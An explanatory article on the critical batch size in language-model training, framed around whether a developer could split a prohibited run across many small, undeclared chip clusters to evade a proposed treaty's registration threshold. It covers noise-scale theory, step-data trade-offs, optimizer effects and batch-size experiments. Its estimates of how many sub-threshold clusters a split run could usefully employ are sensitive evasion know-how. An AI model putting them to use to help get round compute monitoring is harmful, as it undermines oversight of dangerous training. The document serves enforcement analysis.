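# Critical batch size as a limit on splitting AI training across many small clusters

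## Batches, steps and cluster size thresholds

The critical batch size is the amount of data per update beyond which adding machines does little more to shorten a neural network's training. Engineers use it to decide how many chips a training run can usefully employ. It also matters for policy, because it partly determines how far a developer can split a run across small clusters. Some proposals for governing AI would require owners of large clusters of AI chips to register them, and a developer could respond by dividing one run among many clusters too small to require registration.

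### How a language model trains

A language model is a network of numerical parameters, usually billions, that predicts the next token in a passage of text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Training compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and a number called the loss measures the error. A lower loss on text outside the training data means the model predicts more accurately in general.

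Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open manual on training with many chips, divides training into three operations. The forward pass runs text through the model to produce predictions. The backward pass computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. An optimizer then moves all the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and each such update is called a step.

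A gradient computed from a few tokens is unreliable, because any short passage has its own peculiarities. Developers therefore average the gradients over a batch, and the batch size, B, is the number of tokens in it. Hugging Face puts the usual range for recent language models at 4 to 60 million tokens. Meta's Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on about 14 trillion in batches of about 60 million. Dividing total tokens by batch size gives about 350,000 steps for Llama 1 and 233,000 for the DeepSeek model, which processed ten times as much text in fewer steps.

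The amount of computation in a run follows from a simple rule. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook written at Google DeepMind, derives the rule by counting. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs four, because it has to compute two sets of derivatives: one for the parameters of each layer, and one for the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs in order to compute its own gradient. The total is six operations per parameter per token, or

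C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the computation, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The rule is an approximation that leaves out most of the computation for relating the tokens in a passage to one another, which matters little until passages run to tens of thousands of tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, N counts only the parameters in use. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives an early version of the rule in a form more useful here, C ≈ 6NBS, where B is the batch size and S is the number of steps. The two forms agree because the data in a run is the batch size times the number of steps.

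### Sharing a batch among replicas

Data parallelism is the simplest way to train one model on many machines. Each machine, or group of machines, holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and computes a gradient on a different share of the batch. The replicas then exchange and average their gradients and all apply the same update, so they start the next step identical.

Hugging Face gives the example of a batch of 4 million tokens, split into 1,024 passages of about 4,000 tokens each. Each graphics processor (GPU) can hold two passages at a time. A group of 128 GPUs therefore processes 256 passages at once and needs four rounds before it can update the model. A group of 512 GPUs needs only one round, so it reaches the same update from the same batch sooner. With more than 512 GPUs, an owner can leave some idle, give each one less work than it has room for, or enlarge the batch.

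More machines shorten each step in this way, but they cannot run different steps at the same time, because each step starts from the parameters produced by the previous one. A run of 1 trillion tokens with 1 million tokens in each batch has 1 million steps, however many machines share each batch. If each step takes 10 seconds, the run takes about 116 days. If extra machines cut the step to 1 second, the run takes just under 12 days. The only way to train on the same number of tokens in fewer steps is to put more tokens in each batch.

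A batch of 2 million tokens would cut the number of steps to 500,000 if the model still learned as much from each token, which it does up to a point. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) describes a range in which doubling the batch halves the steps needed to reach a given loss, and a range above it in which further increases save few steps because the average gradient over the batch is already close to the true gradient. Reaching a given loss takes at least a minimum number of steps, S_min, however large the batch, and at least a minimum amount of data, E_min, which a run approaches only with small batches. At the critical batch size, B_crit, a run needs twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum data. Researchers predict B_crit from the gradient noise scale, a measure of how much the gradient varies from one example to the next.

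### Why a rule might count chips

Governments writing rules for advanced AI have mostly focused on the total computation used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* traces this approach through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Total computation roughly tracks a model's abilities, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The article compares it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in operations per second, would then be the car's speed.

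A limit on training compute is of little use if nobody knows that a training run is happening. This is one reason for rules about hardware, which inspectors can find and count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines both kinds of rule. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also require every "covered chip cluster" to be housed in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The writers say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

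The draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A covered chip cluster is any set of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents that meets at least one of three conditions: the chips share a location, the links between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or the chips work on the same task over a network. A later revision added a limit on memory. Anything smaller is a sub-threshold cluster, which its owner would not have to declare.

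The drafters are fairly open that the threshold of 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would exceed it, and none would do so by accident. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They also acknowledge that the threshold may one day have to drop to 8.

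Their other reason is the time a large training run would take on so few chips. Running at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which the drafters call realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with undeclared chips could thus reach the level at which monitoring begins, but would find the prohibited level "somewhat impractical". The hardware rule therefore slows a prohibited run on a small cluster but does not make it impossible.

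One cluster working alone would take two years. A hundred such clusters would finish in 7.3 days if they could divide the work perfectly. The draft already forbids this, since it counts clusters that work together on one task as one cluster, whatever the speed of their links. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that a ban works only if it is enforced, and inspectors who find one small group of chips may have trouble proving that it belongs to something larger. The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second partly as a safeguard, because it is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, and developers generally regard ordinary connections as much too slow for training.

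How much protection the threshold gives therefore depends on how badly splitting a run works in practice. Suppose a developer splits a run across sub-threshold clusters, each holding one replica. The protection then depends on how many clusters the developer can use before adding another no longer makes the run noticeably shorter.

### Batch, links and memory

Three different limits bear on the answer, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

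The critical batch size limits how much a larger batch helps. This limit comes from the statistics of learning, so it would remain even if every cluster had unlimited memory and instantaneous links. Each new replica needs a share of the batch. Once the batch is well past the critical size, enlarging it to supply another replica barely reduces the number of training steps needed. Splitting the same batch into smaller shares shortens each step, but only while computation takes up most of the step.

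How long that lasts depends on the links. After computing their gradients, the replicas need some time to exchange and combine them, the synchronisation time, t. The amount they have to send depends on the number of parameters and not on the number of tokens each replica has processed, so smaller shares make the computation shorter and leave the exchange as long as it was. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, another chapter of the DeepMind textbook, turns this into a condition. Computation and exchange can overlap, and the links hold nothing up as long as

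B / X > C′ / W,

where X is the number of chips, C′ the speed of each chip in operations per second and W the speed of its links in bytes per second. For one of Google's own chips, the TPU v5p, the chapter arrives at a minimum of 2,550 tokens per chip, or 850 if the chip uses its links in all three directions.

Those links are very fast. With links of 25 gigabits per second, a cluster of 16 H100s running at the speed Scher and colleagues assume would need about 5 million tokens of its own in every step to meet the same condition. A batch of 60 million tokens, at the top of the usual range, would therefore occupy only 12 clusters. This figure is rough because it assumes that the replicas send their gradients uncompressed after every step. Local-update training, in which replicas take many steps independently before they are combined, exists largely to avoid this constraint.

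A larger batch gives each cluster more to do between exchanges, so slow links matter less. How To Scale Your Model notes that data parallelism could extend to any number of chips if the batch could keep growing. Beyond the critical batch size, however, enlarging the batch does little to reduce the number of training steps. Faster links shorten the synchronisation time but do not lower the minimum number of steps.

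Memory limits the size of the model in plain data parallelism, because each cluster has to hold a complete replica, including the parameters, gradients and optimizer state. In a common configuration this takes 16 bytes per parameter, and Hugging Face gives totals of 1,120 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters and 6,480 gigabytes for one with 405 billion. Neither total includes the intermediate results of the forward pass, which also need memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, which is just enough for the smaller model's 1,120 gigabytes but only about a fifth of what the larger one needs. Adding clusters does not help unless the developer spreads a single replica over several of them. Those clusters must then exchange intermediate results during every step, and the same number of clusters makes fewer replicas.

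Most of what follows concerns the batch limit, which constrains training time but not the total computation of a run. In the formula C ≈ 6NBS, a developer who has raised B as far as is useful can still raise S by training for longer, or N by training a larger model, if the clusters can hold it. The run with 1 million steps of 10 seconds took 116 days. With twice the text and the same batch size, it would take 232 days and perform twice the computation with no additional clusters. Any estimate of how large a divided run can grow must therefore assume a deadline. The two-year figure behind the 16-chip line is similarly based on a judgement about how long a developer would wait.

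## Why larger batches stop saving steps

A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the gradient, which lets the optimizer take a longer step. But even an exact gradient describes the slope of the loss only at the model's current parameters, and a long enough step reaches parameters where the slope is different. This limits how far one step can usefully move the model, however large the batch, so training needs a minimum number of steps.

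*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) turned this reasoning into a formula for how fast the returns diminish. Most later work on the critical batch size either uses or disputes its derivation.

### How much one step can gain

Let G be the true gradient, averaged over the whole source of training data. A batch of B tokens gives an estimate, G_est, which equals G on average but scatters around it. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples, the covariance of the estimate is

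cov(G_est) = Σ/B.

The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each component of the gradient, and its sum, the trace tr(Σ), measures the total scatter. Doubling the batch halves the variance, which cuts the typical error by about 30%. This holds exactly only for independent examples, and neighbouring tokens in a passage are not independent. But when McCandlish and colleagues varied both the number and the length of passages for a language model, the results depended mostly on the total number of tokens.

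The optimizer now subtracts εG_est from the parameters θ, where ε is the step size, or learning rate. For a short step, the new loss is approximately

L(θ − εG_est) ≈ L(θ) − εGᵀG_est + ½ε²G_estᵀHG_est.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes curvature, or how quickly the gradient itself changes as the parameters move. The superscript T marks a transposed vector, so that a product such as GᵀHG is a single number. Averaging over all the batches the optimizer might have drawn gives

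expected loss ≈ L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

The term ε|G|² is the progress from moving downhill. Curvature reduces this progress through GᵀHG, because the slope changes during the step. Noise reduces it further through tr(HΣ)/B, because random movement in a curved valley mostly leads up its sides. Only the noise term depends on the batch size.

Progress grows in proportion to ε and the costs grow with its square, so there is a best step size. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives

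ε_opt = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B),

where ε_max = |G|²/(GᵀHG) is the best step with an exact gradient, and

B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

is the gradient noise scale. It compares the noise cost of a single example with the curvature cost of the exact gradient. Putting ε_opt back into the expected loss gives the largest average improvement from one step:

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), with ΔL_max = ½|G|⁴/(GᵀHG).

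At B = B_noise the step gains half of the maximum.

The Hessian of a large model is expensive to compute. If the loss curved equally in every direction, H would be a multiple of the identity matrix and would cancel out, leaving

B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|²,

the total variance divided by the squared length of the gradient. This is the version that researchers usually measure. Take a model with a single parameter, a true gradient of 1, and single-example gradients with a standard deviation of 10. The variance is 100, so the noise scale is 100 examples. A batch of 10 gains 9% of the maximum per step, a batch of 100 gains 50%, a batch of 1,000 gains 91% and a batch of 10,000 gains 99%. The first tenfold increase makes each step more than five times as productive, and the last one adds about 9%.

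### From one step to a whole run

A step with batch size B makes 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the progress of a step with an exact gradient. Matching one exact-gradient step therefore takes 1 + B_noise/B steps. Each uses B tokens, so together they use B + B_noise tokens.

McCandlish and colleagues add these quantities up over the run. Suppose that exact gradients would reach the target loss in S_min steps, and let B_crit be the noise scale averaged over those steps. Then

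S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B),

and the data is the batch size times the number of steps, or S_min(B + B_crit). As the batch shrinks, the data falls towards S_min × B_crit, which must therefore be E_min. So B_crit = E_min/S_min, and

E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit).

Subtracting 1 from S/S_min leaves B_crit/B, and subtracting 1 from E/E_min leaves B/B_crit. Their product gives the trade-off in one line:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

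| Batch size | Steps | Data | Gain per step, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × B_crit | 6 × S_min | 1.2 × E_min | 17% |
| 1 × B_crit | 2 × S_min | 2 × E_min | 50% |
| 4 × B_crit | 1.25 × S_min | 5 × E_min | 80% |
| 10 × B_crit | 1.1 × S_min | 11 × E_min | 91% |

The top row corresponds to the stricter 20% batch size, B_20, which is one fifth of B_crit under this formula. Some researchers prefer it because it wastes little data. The two definitions give very different numbers for the same run, so interpreting a published "critical batch size" requires knowing which one it uses.

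Suppose a run has an S_min of 100,000 steps and an E_min of 400 billion tokens, so its B_crit is 4 million tokens. At a batch size of 4 million tokens, it needs 200,000 steps and 800 billion tokens. At 16 million it needs 125,000 steps and 2 trillion tokens, and at 40 million it needs 110,000 steps and 4.4 trillion tokens.

If every cluster processes the same number of tokens per step, the number of clusters grows with the batch and the time per step stays fixed. Going from 0.2 to 1 times B_crit then takes five times as many clusters and shortens the run by 67%. Going from 1 to 4 times B_crit takes four times as many and shortens it by 37.5%, and going from 4 to 10 takes two and a half times as many and shortens it by 12%. A developer already at the critical batch size cannot cut the run's length by more than half by enlarging the batch, however many clusters join. Larger batches also require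 more total computation, which rises in proportion to the number of tokens processed, E.

The noise scale changes during a run. As the model improves, G shrinks while the scatter between examples stays roughly the same, so B_noise rises, often by a factor of ten or more. This suggests starting with a small batch and enlarging it. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that the best schedule keeps the batch proportional to the square root of the current noise scale. The right-hand side of the trade-off formula then falls from 1 to γ, which is smaller the more the noise scale varies. For a small image classifier they calculated γ = 24/25, a gain of about 4%. In this theory, a growing batch saves data early on but does not change S_min. In their experiment, it did somewhat better than the theory predicted and seemed to lower S_min as well, which they could not fully explain.

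### Measuring the noise scale during a run

Noise makes a gradient longer on average. The expected squared length of the estimate is

|G_est|² = |G|² + tr(Σ)/B,

so a small batch gives a longer gradient than a large one, and the difference shows how much noise there is. Measuring the squared length at two batch sizes gives two equations with two unknowns:

|G|² ≈ (B_big|G_big|² − B_small|G_small|²) / (B_big − B_small)

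tr(Σ) ≈ (|G_small|² − |G_big|²) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big).

A data-parallel run produces both measurements anyway. Each replica computes a gradient from a small batch, and averaging these gradients gives the gradient for the large batch. Suppose eight replicas process 0.5 million tokens each, for a batch of 4 million. If the squared length averages 5 for the replicas' gradients and 1.5 for the combined gradient, the formulas give |G|² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 2 million, so the noise scale is 2 million tokens.

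Single measurements fluctuate a lot, and a ratio of two noisy estimates is biased. McCandlish and colleagues therefore keep a running average of each quantity and then divide one average by the other.

The learning rate also affects the measured noise scale. A model trained with too low a learning rate settles closer to the bottom of its valley, where the true gradient is small, so its noise scale looks too large. When McCandlish and colleagues temporarily cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the measured noise scale rose by a factor of 16 and later returned to about its old value. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of more than 400 training runs, shows the same sensitivity in newer models. For one language model, learning rates 8 and 16 times the baseline changed the measured noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. However, well-tuned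 runs gave similar noise scales even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16. A developer can therefore estimate the limit from a modest run before paying for a large one, if the learning rate is about right and the noise scale does predict the limit.

### Where the assumptions give way

McCandlish and colleagues refer to the "many unfounded assumptions" in their derivation. They consider a single step, optimize it greedily, and assume plain gradient descent. The simplified version also requires equal curvature in all directions, which they call unrealistic.

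Greedy descent, which follows the exact gradient and always takes the step with the largest immediate gain, makes good progress for a few steps and then nearly stalls. McCandlish and colleagues found that updates in normal training tend to be about twice as long as the greedy optimum. The parameters bounce from side to side across the steep directions of the loss surface while drifting slowly along the shallow ones. The formula for ΔL therefore does not give the actual progress per step. The researchers argue that it still gives the relative speed of different batch sizes, and most of their full training runs did fit the trade-off curve closely.

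Uneven curvature also affects what S_min means. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, studied a simplified loss in which every direction i has its own curvature h_i and its own noise c_i. Under gradient descent, the error in each direction shrinks by a factor of (1 − εh_i) per step until the loss reaches a floor of

εc_i / (2B(2 − εh_i)).

A larger batch lowers the noise floor and so allows a larger ε. But training diverges in the steepest direction if ε exceeds 2/h_i there. Once the batch is large enough for ε to approach that limit, the shallow directions determine how many steps training takes, and a still larger batch cannot speed them up. Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, and preconditioning, which rescales the directions to even out their curvature, both speed up the shallow directions. They also raise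 the noise floor, so they help most with large batches. A better optimizer can therefore lower the minimum number of steps, which also depends on the model and its data.

*Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) solves an even simpler system exactly and finds the same pattern. The largest stable step size grows in proportion to the batch size, then levels off when the batch size is close to the effective rank of the inputs, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably.

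In real language models, a few directions seem to matter far more than the rest. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) raised the batch from 128,000 to 2 million tokens partway through training, which made the loss worse than in a run that kept the small batch. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions removed 35% to 59.5% of this gap over the next 8% of training, while doing so in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3%. This suggests that a single noise scale averages over directions with very different limits. The experiment covers only a short stretch after an abrupt change of batch size, so it does not show how much of the gap the method would remove over a full run.

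In 2018 the simple noise scale matched measured critical batch sizes to within about an order of magnitude, on tasks where those sizes ranged from tens of examples to millions. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) criticize the measure in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, pointing out that developers train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update, and that there is no good reason to expect equal curvature in every direction. For two open language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size they measured directly.

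Part of that gap comes from definitions. Merrill and colleagues looked for the largest batch whose loss recovers to that of smaller batches after a change. Aach and colleagues consider this closer to a maximum stable batch size than to the point where efficiency drops. In their own runs, using a 20% threshold, the noise scale still underestimated the critical batch size for language models and image generators, though not by orders of magnitude, and overestimated it for image classifiers. They suggest uneven curvature as a possible cause, since a few words make up much of any text and most words are rare. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the noise scale as a useful intuition for where returns turn down, not as an exact estimate. For language models, the simple noise scale seems to be consistently too low, so an estimate of the number of useful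 clusters based on it would probably be too low as well.

The trade-off curve does not depend on that prediction, because researchers can fit S_min and E_min to actual runs without measuring the noise. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, challenge the curve itself. Many developers now hold the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end. Zhou and colleagues found that loss curves for different batch sizes cross during the constant phase. Small batches need less data than large ones to reach a high loss, as the formula predicts, but more data to reach a low one. Zhou and colleagues propose a replacement formula with a minimum batch size, below which a run never reaches the target loss, and an optimal batch size, which uses the least data.

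Their five models, of up to 1 billion parameters, all trained at the same learning rate whatever the batch size. The 2018 derivation assumes the best learning rate for each batch size. At a fixed learning rate ε, the simplified loss predicts that a smaller batch stalls at a higher noise floor. The result is a good reason to distrust the formula for small batches in runs like these. For large batches, which matter when adding clusters, the replacement curve still has a minimum number of steps, and the data requirement still climbs steeply as a run approaches that minimum.

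### Noise scales for sign-based and spectral optimizers

Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Sign descent moves every parameter by the same amount, using only the gradient's sign to choose the direction. Spectral descent does something similar for a whole matrix of parameters, by setting all the non-zero singular values of its gradient to 1. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions. These methods matter because Adam behaves somewhat like sign descent, and because Muon, a newer optimizer popular for language models, is spectral descent with momentum.

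For such methods a noisy gradient does a different kind of damage. The update has the same length however noisy the batch is, but some parameters move the wrong way. Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*, repeat the 2018 argument with this in mind. For sign descent they show that the expected gain from one step is at least

ε(‖G‖₁ − ‖σ‖₁/√B) − ½dε².

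Here ‖G‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, ‖σ‖₁ is the sum of their standard deviations across single examples, and d is the number of parameters. Choosing the best ε gives

ΔL = ΔL_max(1 − √(B_sign/B))², with B_sign = (‖σ‖₁/‖G‖₁)²,

for batches larger than B_sign. The spectral version has the same form, with sums of singular values in place of sums of absolute values.

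The curve for sign descent rises more slowly than the one for plain gradient descent. It guarantees no gain when the batch equals the noise scale, and a step reaches half of its maximum gain only at about 11.7 times the noise scale. The gain per token peaks at four times the noise scale, close to the setting that worked best in Naganuma and colleagues' language-model experiments. At 100 times the noise scale, plain gradient descent reaches 99% of its maximum gain and sign descent 81%. If real runs followed this curve, the simple trade-off formula would no longer hold, and extra clusters would keep saving a modest number of steps over a wider range of batch sizes. But the curve is only a lower bound and still assumes equal curvature in every direction, so Naganuma and colleagues leave the constant between noise scale and batch size for the developer to tune.

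They also changed how the noise is measured. Comparing one local gradient with the global average gives an erratic estimate, so they treat each replica's gradient as a separate sample and compute the variance across replicas. In the basic set-up, each replica has to store one more gradient-sized array and take part in one more exchange, which takes significant time over slow links.

In the experiments, the batch grew along with the new noise scale. For a model with 160 million parameters, Muon and Signum (sign descent with momentum) needed roughly two-thirds fewer steps to reach about the same loss as with a small constant batch. At 1 billion parameters, where the comparison run used a larger batch, the savings were smaller, at 32% for plain sign descent and 12% for Signum. AdamW, the standard variant of Adam, did not reach the comparison run's loss. The two-thirds savings may therefore be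 partly due to a small starting batch, and it would be unsafe to assume that large runs would save as much.

Theory gives some reason to expect sign-based methods to tolerate larger batches. When noise dominates, the sign of a gradient component is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and this advantage grows with the square root of the batch size. A larger batch therefore makes more progress per step even at the same learning rate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, prove for a simplified regression problem that sign descent can use larger batches than plain gradient descent with the same data efficiency, and so take fewer steps. But whether a method has a larger critical batch size can depend on how the term is defined. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) defines it as the batch size that minimizes total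 gradient computation. On a small image task, this was lower for Muon than for AdamW, although Muon handled large batches better.

In the formulas for all these optimizers, the gain per step levels off as the batch grows, so training always takes some minimum number of steps. The choice of optimizer affects how low that minimum is and how large a batch it takes to get near it. Naganuma and colleagues regard the correct noise scale as an open problem for Muon and AdamW as developers run them, with momentum and other running averages. A usable critical batch size for those optimizers has to come from training at many batch sizes and counting the steps.

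## Experiments that vary the batch size

Counting the steps needed to reach a chosen loss at many batch sizes requires a lot of compute, mainly because each batch size works best with its own learning rate, and finding that rate takes many runs. A badly tuned large-batch run needs more steps than a well-tuned one, which makes the critical batch size look smaller than it is.

### The surveys of 2018

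McCandlish and colleagues tested their noise scale in this way on image classifiers, image generators, a language model and agents that play video games. For each batch size they searched a grid of learning rates, and they widened the search if the best value lay at its edge. They then set a series of goals for each task, such as error rates of 20%, 10% and 7%. For every goal and batch size they kept the run that got there fastest. Fitting the trade-off formula to these runs gave B_crit. The noise scale came from a single well-tuned run per task. Some of their averages over training were:

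| Task | Unit | Measured B_crit | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for photographs of house numbers | images | 40 | 2 |
| Classifier for handwritten digits | images | 200 | 900 |
| Classifier for house numbers | images | 500 | 4,000 |
| Classifier for ImageNet, a large photograph collection | images | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Language model | tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota 2 (a video game), one against one | frames | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |
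| Dota 2, five against five | frames | over 8,000,000 (estimate) | 24,000,000 |

The noise scale mostly agrees with the measured limits to within an order of magnitude, which is impressive for a measurement that takes so little compute, given that the limits differ by a factor of up to 75,000. But it was 20 times too low for the autoencoder and 8 times too high for the house-number classifier, so a developer could not have relied on it to decide between 10 clusters and 100.

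McCandlish and colleagues give the range of limits as 20 to over 10 million, but the upper figure is a lower bound based on the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team was already using. Training five-against-five Dota at many batch sizes to measure the limit would have taken too much compute. The language model was a single-layer LSTM, a type of network that transformers have since replaced, and it read only 20 tokens at a time, so its limit of 100,000 tokens is a poor guide to current models. The limit's growth from only about 700 tokens early in training is more interesting.

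The ImageNet result also shows how much a limit depends on the training method. Other groups had already trained ImageNet classifiers without losing efficiency at batches of 64,000 images, about four times the limit McCandlish and colleagues measured. McCandlish's group points out that it had not used the latest techniques, such as a separate learning rate for each layer.

Shallue, Lee and colleagues at Google Brain studied this dependence on a much larger scale in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018). They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of a model, a dataset and a training algorithm. At every batch size they retuned the learning rate, the momentum and any learning rate schedule, usually with 100 trials, and kept the trial that reached the goal in the fewest steps.

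The curve of training steps against batch size had the same shape for every workload. Doubling the batch at first halved the steps, which is called perfect scaling, then helped less, and eventually no longer reduced the steps at all. But perfect scaling ended at a batch size of 16 examples for some workloads and 8,192 for others, and the largest useful batch ranged from about 512 to 65,536.

The optimizer accounted for some of this variation. For a small image classifier, perfect scaling ended at a batch size of 16 with plain gradient descent and 256 with a form of momentum. The model mattered too. A transformer could use larger batches than an LSTM on the same text, and narrow transformers could use larger batches than wide ones. The dataset mattered less, and its size had no consistent effect.

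Shallue and colleagues could also explain why earlier studies had disagreed about large batches. Many of those studies had tuned the learning rate at one batch size and used a rule of thumb for the others, such as raising it in proportion to the batch size. No such rule held across all the workloads, so the results favoured whichever batch size the researchers had tuned. Other studies had given every batch size the same amount of data. A large batch can then match a small one only while scaling is perfect. That comparison hides the range in which a developer can still save time by training on more data, which matters most to a developer with spare clusters and a deadline. When Shallue and colleagues tuned each batch size separately, a larger batch never needed more steps. They also found no evidence that large batches make a model worse on new data.

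Their method had weaknesses. They chose the search ranges by hand, and they counted a batch size as successful even if only one trial in 100 reached the goal. They also tested only plain gradient descent and two forms of momentum. Developers train current language models with Adam or newer optimizers, so the study's numbers do not apply to those models. However, the sixteenfold change from momentum is a good reason to distrust any critical batch size published without naming the optimizer.

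### Twice the data or a fifth more

Later results are harder to compare because researchers use "critical batch size" for different quantities. *Power Lines* (2025), which fits scaling laws for batch size, keeps the 2018 definition, under which training at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum data, an efficiency of 50%. Zhang and colleagues allow only 20% more data than an efficient small-batch run needs. Merrill and colleagues accept a batch size if it raises the loss by no more than 0.01 compared with smaller batches.

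The trade-off formula links the definitions that count data. Since a run needs 1 + B/B_crit times the minimum data, allowing 20% extra gives B_20 = 0.2 × B_crit, so B_crit is five times B_20. For the earlier example of a run with an S_min of 100,000 steps and an E_min of 400 billion tokens, different tolerances pick out these points on the same curve:

| Extra data accepted | Batch size | Steps | Clusters, at 100,000 tokens each per step |
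|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 million tokens | 1,100,000 | 4 |
| 20% (B_20) | 0.8 million tokens | 600,000 | 8 |
| 50% | 2 million tokens | 300,000 | 20 |
| 100% (B_crit) | 4 million tokens | 200,000 | 40 |

A run on 40 clusters would take a third as many steps as a run on 8, so 8 clusters are not enough to bring the run within a factor of two of its minimum length.

The factor is exactly five only in comparison with the theoretical minimum, which no real run reaches. Zhang and colleagues compare with an actual run at a small batch size, B_0, which itself needs slightly more data than the minimum. The condition is then

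1 + B_20/B_crit = 1.2 × (1 + B_0/B_crit),

which gives

B_20 = B_crit/5 + 1.2 × B_0.

In one of their examples, B_20 is about 1.9 million tokens and B_0 is 131,000. Solving for B_crit gives 8.8 million tokens, or 4.6 times B_20. With a batch of 1.9 million tokens, the run takes 5.6 times the minimum number of steps. Enlarging the batch to B_crit would cut the run's length by 64% but require 4.6 times as many clusters.

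Definitions based on loss are harder to convert, because the value of a small difference in loss depends on how fast the loss is falling. If doubling the data would lower the loss by 0.05, making up a rise of 0.01 takes about 15% more data. Later in training, when a doubling might lower the loss by only 0.02, making up the same rise takes about 41% more. A fixed tolerance in loss therefore allows for more extra data as a run goes on. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) compares batch sizes by loss in this way. With 10.4 billion tokens of training data, the best loss varied by no more than 0.001 for batches from 256,000 to 1 million tokens, and was within 0.004 for 2 million. The conclusion was that every batch size tested was below the limit, which gives a lower bound on the limit but no estimate of it.

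The critical batch size also depends on how performance is measured. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) reports a critical batch size of about 570 examples for training a model of users' behaviour to a given loss. In the same runs, it was about a third of that for measures that depend mainly on the model's top-ranked predictions.

Some researchers look for a bend in a plot of steps against batch size instead of fitting a formula. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) warns that this can mislead. On logarithmic axes, perfect scaling is a straight line with a slope of −1. If the steps fall faster than that, the plot can have several bends, none of which is a critical batch size. This happens when the smallest batches are themselves inefficient, as Zhou and colleagues found with a constant learning rate. The fit in *How to Allocate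 Your Tokens?* (2026) allows for this by letting the most efficient batch be larger than a single example, which the 2018 formula does not. In *Power Lines*, the loss also rose below a certain batch size, but the differences were small once the researchers had tuned weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training. These complications matter much more for choosing a small batch than for estimating the maximum number of clusters.

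### The noise scale in newer models

Aach and colleagues ran the most recent broad test of the noise scale. Their dataset covers 433 training runs: 180 of image classifiers, 178 of language models and 75 of image generators. The models had 11 million to 1 billion parameters. The language models trained on 20 billion tokens, in batches of 33,000 to 2.1 million tokens. For each target loss and batch size, the researchers selected the learning rate that reached the loss with the least data. They then found the batch size that needed 20% more data than the smallest batch.

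This limit reached about a million tokens for language models and tens of thousands of images for classifiers, but only hundreds of images for image generators. The noise scale described earlier was too low for generative models and too high for classifiers at tolerances of 10%, 30% and 50%, although the gap for classifiers largely closed at 50%. Among the 2018 models, it was also too low for the autoencoder and too high for the image classifiers, but about right for the language model.

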